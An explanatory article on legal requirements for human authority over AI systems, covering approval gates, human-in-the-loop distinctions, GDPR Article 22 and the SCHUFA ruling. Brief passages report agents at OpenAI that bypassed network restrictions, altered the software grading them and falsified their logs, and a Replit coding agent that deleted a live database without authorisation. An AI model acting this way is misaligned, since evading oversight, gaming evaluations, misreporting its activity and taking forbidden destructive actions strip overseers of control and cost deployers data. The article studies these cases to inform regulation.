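# Legal requirements for human authority over AI systems

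## What it means for a person to keep authority over an AI system

Legal requirements for human authority over AI systems let a system do much of a job at its own speed, but identifiable people must keep the power to approve certain decisions and to stop the system, and must answer for how they use that power. A few such rules are already law. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 1 October that Newsom had signed an act that bars software from dismissing a worker on its own. Many other rules are still bills or proposals. Lawyers, engineers and legislators use overlapping terms for these different powers.

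### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer that receives about 400 invoices a week might use an AI agent to process them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions, not only by producing text. This one opens each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the warehouse recorded the delivery, looks up the supplier's bank details and instructs the bank to pay. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The software company that built the agent is the provider. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that enterprises now let AI carry out some accounts-payable work from end to end with little human intervention.

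The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its "autonomy", the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal. A system can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an agent with read-only access to a company's bank account might plan all its own work but be unable to pay anybody, while a script that follows fixed steps might be able to send millions.

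*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) states that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. For example, the invoice agent may have excellent evidence that an €80,000 bill is genuine even though the company has not given it permission to pay bills of that size.

### The six parts of an authority gate

Suppose the company decides that the finance manager must approve large payments before they are made. It has set up an authority gate, a point at which an AI system's proposed action cannot take effect until an authorised person approves it. The instruction "a human approves large payments" leaves most of that gate undefined. A full description has six parts, which for the invoice agent might read as follows.

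1. What triggers the gate: any payment above €10,000, and any payment to a bank account that the company has not paid before.
2. Who holds the power: the finance manager, or one named deputy when she is away.
3. What that person sees: the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record, the bank details with any change marked, and the agent's stated reason for paying.
4. How long that person has: two working days.
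5. What happens if nobody answers: the payment stays on hold and the finance director receives a notice.
6. What record remains: who decided, when, on which documents, and what the bank then did.

Approval gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's approval while they run. The settings for these gates vary a great deal.

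The systems in that survey differ in what triggers a pause. Some pause at every action, some only when an action would leave a closed test environment, and some only when the software estimates that the risk is high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sorts actions into three tiers: reading and searching go ahead freely, recoverable actions go ahead with a notice to the user, and irreversible or high-stakes actions, including sending money, must wait for approval. Singapore's IMDA framework also calls for approval of irreversible actions and lists payments among them. But it treats email as irreversible, while the handbook treats it as recoverable, so sharing a principle doesn't settle which actions need approval.

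Different people can hold authority over different actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats authority as specific to an action, so one participant may propose, another approve, and another stop the work. In the manufacturer's case, the finance manager might approve payments, while the head of purchasing controls the list of suppliers and the IT department can switch the agent off.

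Approval prompts can give the approver very little information. Wang and colleagues found some that amounted to "Allow this action?" with no context, and others that displayed the raw computer command, which a technical user can judge but most other people can't. More informative prompts previewed every change to a file. IMDA describes a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent that explains a complex command in plain language, including its side effects, before the user approves it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing whether a non-expert could understand from a request for a high-consequence action what authority they are lending. A request that reads only "Approve payment 88213?" would fail this test because it doesn't give a finance manager enough information to understand that.

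A deadline for approval should come with a rule for what happens if nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company software, approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or keeps it on hold, as the organisation chooses. IMDA recommends refusal by default when supervisors can't be reached. If the manufacturer instead released each payment after two days without an answer, the finance manager could still block a payment within that time, but her approval would no longer be necessary.

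*Agentic Artifact Creation* sets the standard that the record should let an independent reviewer reconstruct the source, decision, approval and action. One of IMDA's case studies, which is similar to the invoice example, describes a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. The human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer before each monthly run. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the permitted scope, and a tamper-proof ledger logs each step, including the blocked ones.

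### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, each covered action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and may intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen, who write about power grids and other critical infrastructure, call this the crucial distinction among forms of oversight. They write that a supervisor on the loop can override the system, whereas in the loop, approval is "part of the decision itself".

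If the finance manager is at lunch, the agent holds a €40,000 payment until she approves it when she is in the loop, but sends it without her approval when she is on the loop. The same agent can work both ways at once, for example if she watches a live list of the small payments and approves the large ones. IMDA uses a similar distinction to grade human involvement at four levels: a person approves every action, approves significant steps such as any payment, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or only observes, with a possible audit later.

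Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including people whom others would place "on" the loop. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because they wanted to study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do the job. They add that whether a system can work autonomously is a separate question from whether a person takes part. For example, a car that can drive itself everywhere may still have a driver who can take the wheel.

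### Presence, formal power and usable power

An accounts clerk who receives a copy of every payment notice is present in the process but cannot refuse a payment. The finance manager has formal power, because company rules entitle her to reject a payment. That power is usable only if a rejection would actually stop the payment and she can reach a considered decision before the money leaves.

Software can fail to carry out a person's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of whether agents act when a person approves and stop when a person rejects. Four publicly available workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, carried out the protected action after the person chose Reject. After seven of 300 paired approvals, the work remained unfinished.

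A person's authority also depends on when the software checks for approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) concerns agents that act on an approval they observed earlier. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment at ten o'clock and withdraws her approval at eleven, when the warehouse reports faulty goods. An agent that relies on the ten o'clock approval may still pay at noon. An agent might also send a different amount from the one she approved. The paper proposes checking, just before the effect becomes durable, that current authority covers the exact action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the related problem that cancelling a task may block new actions but let those already under way finish.

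Even when the software is sound, a person can have too little time to intervene. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen cases, identified by the US road safety regulator, in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before impact. Each driver was present and had formal power over the car, but nobody can use that power in under a second.

Zheng and colleagues regard approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or pass it upwards. Otherwise, they think the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. This is also called nominal review or rubber-stamping, and researchers have measured it in experiments. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish formal authority from influence. If the invoice agent selects which documents reach the finance manager, it shapes her decision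 without having the right to approve it.

### A definition of control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an October paper about the companies that build the most advanced AI, combines these conditions into one definition. Under its definition, control belongs to identifiable people or institutions who can in practice notice when something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, and block, halt or restrict the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They are also accountable if they fail to use that capacity when they should. Under this definition, being able to warn, audit or recommend a halt is not enough.

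They then divide control into two kinds. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. The n8n workflows that ignored a rejection were a failure of technical control. A finance manager with a working Reject button and 300 requests to clear before five o'clock has technical control but very little institutional control. Technical control is necessary for institutional control but not sufficient.

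Under this definition, a person has control over an irreversible decision only until it takes effect. If the company cannot recover a transfer made by the invoice agent, the finance manager's control over that payment ends when the bank executes it, even if her job description gives her authority over it. The word "identifiable" in the definition also matters, because an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey and they advise treating the figure as rough.

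Authority retention is the continuing ability of identifiable people to refuse, change, stop or reverse what an AI system does, in time to affect the outcome. A gate is one way to secure it.

### Three rules for the same agent

A legislator worried about the invoice agent could write several kinds of rules. An autonomy limit restricts how independently an AI system may act, regardless of who supervises it. An authority gate requires a person to approve certain actions before the system takes them. A disclosure duty requires the company to reveal what it has delegated to the system.

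| Rule | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy limit: "An AI agent may prepare payments but may not send them." | Sending any payment, even €40 for stationery with the finance manager watching and agreeing | Reading, matching and drafting without supervision; a person then makes each payment at the bank |
| Authority gate: "No payment above €10,000 takes effect until the finance manager approves it." | Sending €10,001 without her approval | Any number of smaller payments with nobody watching, and a payment of any size once she has approved it |
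| Disclosure duty: "The company must report each year how many payments the agent sent without a person's approval, and who could have stopped them." | Omitting or misstating the figures or the names | Sending every payment without approval, so long as the company reports it |

Suppose a genuine invoice for €40,000 arrives at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Under the autonomy limit, the agent drafts the payment and a person logs in to the bank on Monday to make it. Under the gate, the draft also waits until Monday, but the agent sends the money itself as soon as the finance manager approves. Under the disclosure duty alone, the agent pays the supplier within five minutes and the company includes the payment in its annual count. Some authors prefer gates to autonomy limits because gates slow the agent only where approval is required.

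People sometimes mix up these labels. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a "limit on how autonomous" AI systems will be. The limit is a requirement that the system ask a person before any consequential action, such as a high-value transaction, so it is an authority gate. The gate would be demanding, because the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, and the AI system might have to quiz them to check.

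### The words that laws use

Statutes and bills use their own terms, including "human oversight", "human review" and "meaningful human involvement". California's SB 833, a bill on AI in critical infrastructure, would have required a "human oversight mechanism". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a person would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. But if the state agency's own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead of approving them in advance.

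SB 833 stalled in the Assembly in 2025, and its sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with a bill on electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). The new bill, SB 1011, referred to a "mandatory human approval step" and required enough staff that review would not be "rendered nominal by understaffing", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

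The main legal forms are these:

- A reserved decision is one that a person must make. California's new employment act, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, described it before the governor signed, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- A standard for human review defines what the person must do for the review to count; under the same act, an employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a human "corroborate" its output.
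- A design duty governs how providers build a system and how deployers staff it, as when the EU's AI Act calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- A stop power is legal authority, with the technical means to use it, to halt a system that is already running.
- A disclosure duty makes an organisation reveal which decisions it has delegated to AI, whether to the public, to a regulator or to the person whom a decision affects.

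## Why regulate authority instead of autonomy

These legal forms all govern what people may or must do around an AI system. A legislator could instead cap the system's independence, as the autonomy limit on the invoice agent does. Supporters of authority rules think such a cap restricts the wrong thing.

### The argument for authority rules

The harm the invoice agent can cause depends on what it can do without permission. If it can only draft payments, it can misread a thousand invoices and the manufacturer loses only the time it takes to correct them. If it can send money, one misread invoice may cost €80,000, even if the agent's skill and independence are the same.

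*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates reach from autonomy much as IMDA does. It defines autonomy as the extent to which designers have built an agent to run without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design choice. One of its examples is an agent that runs all day unsupervised with a calculator as its only tool. A law that limited only autonomy would restrict that agent most, even though it can do very little.

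The law can require approval for actions that can't readily be undone and leave the rest alone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an action's reversibility depends on the tool and on how practical it is to undo the action, not on who authorised it. A mistaken draft can be fixed whenever somebody notices it, but approving a bank transfer is useful only before the money is sent.

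*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that works roughly this way. At its "approve" setting, agents read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. Submitting a computing job always requires the user's confirmation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

An authority rule also avoids having to define "autonomy", a term researchers disagree about. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of a program's operation the model controls, with the top grade for models that create and execute new code. Consider a coding assistant that writes a script and runs it only after an engineer approves. Feng and colleagues would give it low autonomy if it had to consult the engineer before every action, but it could reach the top grade on Mitchell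 and Ghosh's scale. A statute that capped "autonomy" might therefore permit or forbid this product depending on which definition the drafters used. The €10,000 payment rule needs neither definition, and it still applies if the manufacturer switches to a stronger model.

Regulating authority has a limited advantage, because drafters must still define the actions the law covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common method in which software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Categories that are too coarse delay safe work, while overly fine ones are hard to maintain. Legislators would face the same choice and would have to revisit their list when agents gain new tools. Still, courts are already familiar with actions such as payments and dismissals.

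The last part of the argument is about who answers for a decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that organisations can tolerate giving employees a lot of authority because employees have professional responsibilities, careers and reputations, and face penalties. Software has none of these, so a company that replaces a clerk with an agent loses those controls. A human approval gate brings back a person who is subject to them.

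Companies remain liable even without a gate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Ineliminable Anchor* how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument. A gate adds a named individual and a record of the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record alone provides only an explanation, and that accountability also requires possible consequences. They would judge how the person decided rather than the outcome, because penalties for bad outcomes encourage people to avoid hard cases, just as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep the death rate down.

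### How much reviewing a gate requires

Suppose a system takes 2,000 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 4,000 minutes of work every hour, or about 67 people working without a break. If the law requires human approval for only 1% of the actions, one person can do the 20 reviews in 40 minutes.

| Share of actions gated | Reviews per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewing time per hour | Reviewers needed |
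|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 minutes | 67 |
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 200 minutes | 4 |
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 400 minutes | 7 |

The last row matters because the gated 1% will tend to be the hard cases. Two minutes may be enough to check an ordinary invoice but not an €80,000 one with new bank details.

Delay also grows faster than workload. If requests arrive at random and one person takes exactly two minutes to review each, the average wait before a review starts is ρ/(2μ(1 − ρ)) hours, where μ is the number of reviews that person can do in an hour (30) and ρ is the fraction of the hour that reviews fill. With 20 requests an hour, the average wait is two minutes. With 29 it is 29 minutes, and with 30 the queue grows without limit. A trigger that catches 1.5% of actions instead of 1% produces 50% more requests, which can be enough to turn a manageable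 queue into a permanent backlog.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

However, gating only the irreversible actions lets small errors accumulate in the ungated work. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this lower bound at or above a target τ, L can be at most ln τ / ln p, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 13 steps. If every action counted as a step, 2,000 actions an hour would need about 154 checks an hour, which is more than five people could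 do at two minutes per check. With p = 0.999, the limit is 692 steps, or about three checks an hour. Li and colleagues would automate the routine checks once someone has validated them, and would always check before an irreversible action.

### Banning full autonomy, or slowing development

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, think some agents should not exist, however well people supervise them. They argue that risks to people increase as users cede control. Unlike a simple system, a multi-step agent carries a wrong answer into its next step. An outsider may also hijack an agent and use it to extract confidential information. They worry most about systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because these could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Their argument rests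 on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and they did not count harms at each level of autonomy.

The possibility that agents might override control is a serious problem for authority rules, since a gate is useless if the agent can go around it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which agents under training and evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The agents also altered the software that graded them and falsified their activity logs, all without a person directing the individual steps.

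An agent must not be able to change its own controls without permission. In PegasusAI Studio's "approve" setting, for example, an agent must ask before writing outside the project folders, because doing so could change its permissions. If engineers can enforce this restriction, the system closely resembles the semi-autonomous kind that Mitchell and colleagues favour. A legal requirement to ask permission offers little protection without that enforcement, and the case for a ban is then stronger.

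Others think that only slower development would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Being Against Handoverism*. He knows of no plan for avoiding a handover of control to AI that is less bad than not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control with the help of AI monitoring, but Mowshowitz objects that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set.

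The underlying concern is whether there is enough time to assess each system. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. If a company trains its next system before anyone has assessed the last one, its named decision-maker has authority over a system that nobody has examined properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants reports on how much of the development work companies have automated.

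An authority rule can affect the pace of AI development if it covers decisions such as whether to start a large training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor who could stop a training run from starting if it would use more than a set amount of computing. Someone can consistently want both slower frontier development and rules on who approves a manufacturer's payments and dismissals, since neither would achieve the other's purpose.

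### Bottlenecks and competition

Suppose a rival manufacturer's agent pays suppliers within five minutes and earns discounts for early payment, while the finance manager's approval takes up to two days. Her company might respond by raising the approval threshold to €50,000, then letting her approve payments in batches, then replacing approval with a monthly sample check. The approval requirement could disappear this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

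Software makes it easy to change an AI agent's autonomy. PegasusAI Studio, for example, has an "autopilot" setting that lets the agent act without confirmation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy in general as something an organisation can set for each task and tool in the software around the model.

A company that voluntarily requires human approval for its AI systems' actions puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Requiring approval for fewer actions reduces this competitive pressure, but a legal requirement is a better answer because it imposes the same delay on every company it covers. However, it doesn't cover companies abroad, and legislators may exempt cases where approval would be a bottleneck, as California's SB 833 did with its exception for disruptive approvals.

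Rosenbacke and colleagues also reply on commercial grounds. A hospital or bank can use AI in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions to a patient or regulator, so a supplier that can show who checked the system and who could stop it should win customers. They concede that this happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask for that evidence. Three of them work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in whether that happens.

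The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This could keep the requirements from becoming pointless, but competition could also push companies to use it to remove them, because a company that judges its own agent reliable saves the reviewer's salary. A statute that allows relaxation would need to specify who assesses the evidence of reliability.

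Some systems must act faster than any person can respond, so requiring human approval for each action would create an unworkable bottleneck. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard letting such a system run as a decision that gives away control, and would require two people to authorise that decision in advance.

### The Red Flag Act comparison

Matt Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, thinks human approval is usually the wrong control and is applied at the wrong time. His *The red flag for AI?* (2026) compares human approval to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. The rule warned other road users but limited the vehicle to walking speed.

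Palmer finds four common elements in demands for "substantive" human review: it happens before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer can change the outcome, understands the system, and engages with the evidence instead of deferring to the output. He rejects the timing requirement but accepts the other three, which he thinks should apply to the oversight system as a whole, with quick ways to contest and correct a decision. He would control repeated errors with testing before release, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. He would also have a genuinely different AI model review the output.

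The comparison is a persuasive argument against a rule that every decision must wait for a person, and the figure of 67 reviewers supports it. But Palmer keeps human review for "a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual", so he accepts selective review and disagrees about how many decisions should require it. Formal requirements cover a narrow class of decisions, but he also makes the fair practical complaint that the expectation of a human checkpoint spreads from there into procurement standards and internal policies.

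His alternatives work less well for irreversible actions. A circuit breaker can prevent a second error but may come too late for the first. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on code changes. Monitoring might have caught the deletion quickly, but only after the database was gone.

Independent AI review has a different limit. Li and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee a correct verdict when two cases that need different verdicts produce the same evidence. Suppose a supplier's bank details change, and the file looks exactly the same whether the supplier or a fraudster sent the new details. A monitor that reads only the file must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same file doesn't help. Somebody has to bring in outside information,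 for example by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. The result still allows for a good success rate, and a different model may well catch mistakes in the first one's reasoning.

A finance manager who reads only the agent's file can't tell the two cases apart either, and an AI reviewer with access to an independent register of bank accounts might do better. Li and colleagues accept that organisations can automate routine checking, but argue that people should keep the authority to set and revise the purposes and standards that the checks apply.

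### An approver who cannot understand the proposal

A related objection is that an approval gate offers no protection if the approver can't understand what she is approving. Automation can worsen this problem over time. Li and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which machines take over the routine work that would have given operators practice and leave them the hardest exceptions.

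At many approval gates, the approver doesn't need to understand the AI system. A finance manager approving a payment doesn't know how the model matched the invoice to the purchase order. She needs to know whether the goods arrived and who owns the bank account, and she can check both without that knowledge. The gate works here because checking the proposed payment is much easier than preparing it.

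Approvers can't always check a proposal independently. If an AI system proposes a change to the training of its successor, there may be no separate record to consult, and the only explanation may come from the system itself. One reply is to require approvers to refuse whenever they can't establish what an action would do. This rule would still protect people, though it would give up any benefit the proposal had. It also depends on approvers admitting that they don't understand and then refusing under pressure, and experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that they would. The objection is therefore largely right about how people are likely to use approval gates for proposals that nobody can check independently.

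### The Manchester Compact

Governments have begun to endorse human control as a general principle. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

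- AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

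Burnham relied on a letter of 29 November 2026 from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The Compact is so far a political statement that combines control with transparency. Its first guardrail would be compatible with a human on the loop and doesn't require anyone's approval in advance. The announcement doesn't specify which systems and actions the Compact covers, who would have the power to intervene, or how quickly they must be able to do so. The Compact creates no supervisory body or penalties, and a developer could endorse all four guardrails without changing who approves what.

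The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Two days later, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), on the Greek news site Enikos, relayed a Politico analysis that Britain's first task is to reach consensus on technical standards, and that the obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreement inside the British government.

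The American reservations predate the Compact. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press member countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), also from September, ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". Shared technical standards could fit that position, but an international body with the power to stop a system would be much harder to reconcile with it.

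## Decisions the law reserves for people

The Manchester Compact does not specify which decisions must be left to people, but some statutes have done so since the 1970s. France's data protection law of January 1978 covered decisions that assess a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile of the person. Public bodies and private companies, such as banks, could use a profile as long as it was not the "sole basis" of their decision.

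Later European law kept the weaker wording. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and so does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in May 2018. Legislators and officials elsewhere have worded their rules for civil servants, doctors and military commanders differently. The protection each rule gives depends on its wording, its exceptions, and what people can do after a breach.

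### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, as reproduced on GDPR.eu, gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan is the standard example of a similarly significant effect.

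Many automated decisions fall outside the article. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, covers the version of Article 22 that Britain kept after leaving the EU in its guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* The guidance treats choosing which advertisement to show a customer as a decision about that customer, but the article restricted such a decision only if there was "no human involvement" and the effect was serious enough. Article 22 also protects individuals and not companies, so it would not apply if the invoice agent rejected an €80,000 bill from a limited company, but it would apply if software dismissed the finance manager.

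A solely automated decision is lawful in three cases:

- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If a controller breaches someone's rights, that person can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. The regulator can fine the controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

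Article 22 therefore requires a person to take part before a decision is made, unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the decision can be automated, and a person reviews it only if the individual asks. For example, if an online lender relies on the contract exception and its software refuses an application, the refusal takes effect at once. The applicant can then demand that an employee reconsider it, which is an appeal rather than an authority gate.

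### The SCHUFA judgment

A loan dispute in Germany tested the scope of "solely". SCHUFA, a credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet future payments. A lender turned down a customer, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor, which it regarded as a trade secret. The Hesse state data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in October 2021.

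SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. If that were right, Article 22 might have applied to neither of them, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender's decision would have involved an employee.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists the three conditions that had to be met: a decision about an individual, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that granting or refusing credit was the kind of decision the article covers. It was less clear whether a score counted as a "decision".

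The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of lenders' behaviour. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes from the judgment. So even if bank employees took part, they nearly always followed the score. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing a credit score counts as automated decision-making when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

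The ruling moves the legal duty from the lender to the firm that supplies the score. SCHUFA now needs its own exception, which will usually have to be authorisation by national law, because it will rarely have a contract with the loan applicant or the applicant's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on credit scoring qualifies. Firms that score job applicants or tenants for other companies could be in the same position if their customers rely as heavily on the scores.

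The court also settled an older argument about the phrase "the right not to be subject to", which some lawyers had read as a right that has no effect until a person invokes it. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains. This matters because an applicant who receives a two-line refusal usually doesn't know that software wrote it.

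The "draws strongly" test works at the extremes but poorly in between. If a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as the decision. If it refuses 60, the score probably doesn't, but the court gave no figure. The test measures how much the outcome depends on the machine, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the employees were careless. A conscientious loan officer who checks every file may still agree with an accurate score 97 times out of 100.

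The ruling also leaves a gap for lenders that build their own scoring software. It concerns a score that one organisation passes to another, and there is no third party when a bank computes the score itself and an employee then confirms the result. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover that case, which it could do because the applicant's position is the same.

### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

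Britain has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards, and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

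Under Article 22A, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. This wording is wider than the old definition. A literal reader of the old guidance could have put a decision outside Article 22 because an employee clicked "Confirm" without reading anything. Under the new wording, that click shouldn't be enough to exclude the decision.

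But meeting the definition now has far fewer consequences. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for only two groups of decisions. The first is significant decisions that use special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. These need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. The second is decisions whose legal ground is a "recognised legitimate interest", a new ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime or responding to an emergency. Organisations may automate all other decisions, subject to the ordinary rules on using personal data.

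A letting agent may use software that rejects tenants without human review if the software relies on income and payment history. If it uses medical records, the agent must meet one of the conditions in Article 22B. Under the EU's rule, the agent would need a contract, a law or explicit consent even if the software used only income.

Article 22C requires four safeguards for the decisions it allows. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these has to happen before the decision takes effect, so most significant decisions in Britain are no longer reserved for people. The law gives the individual a way to reach a human being afterwards, but this is less useful to someone refused a tenancy if another tenant has moved in than if the agent can still reverse the decision.

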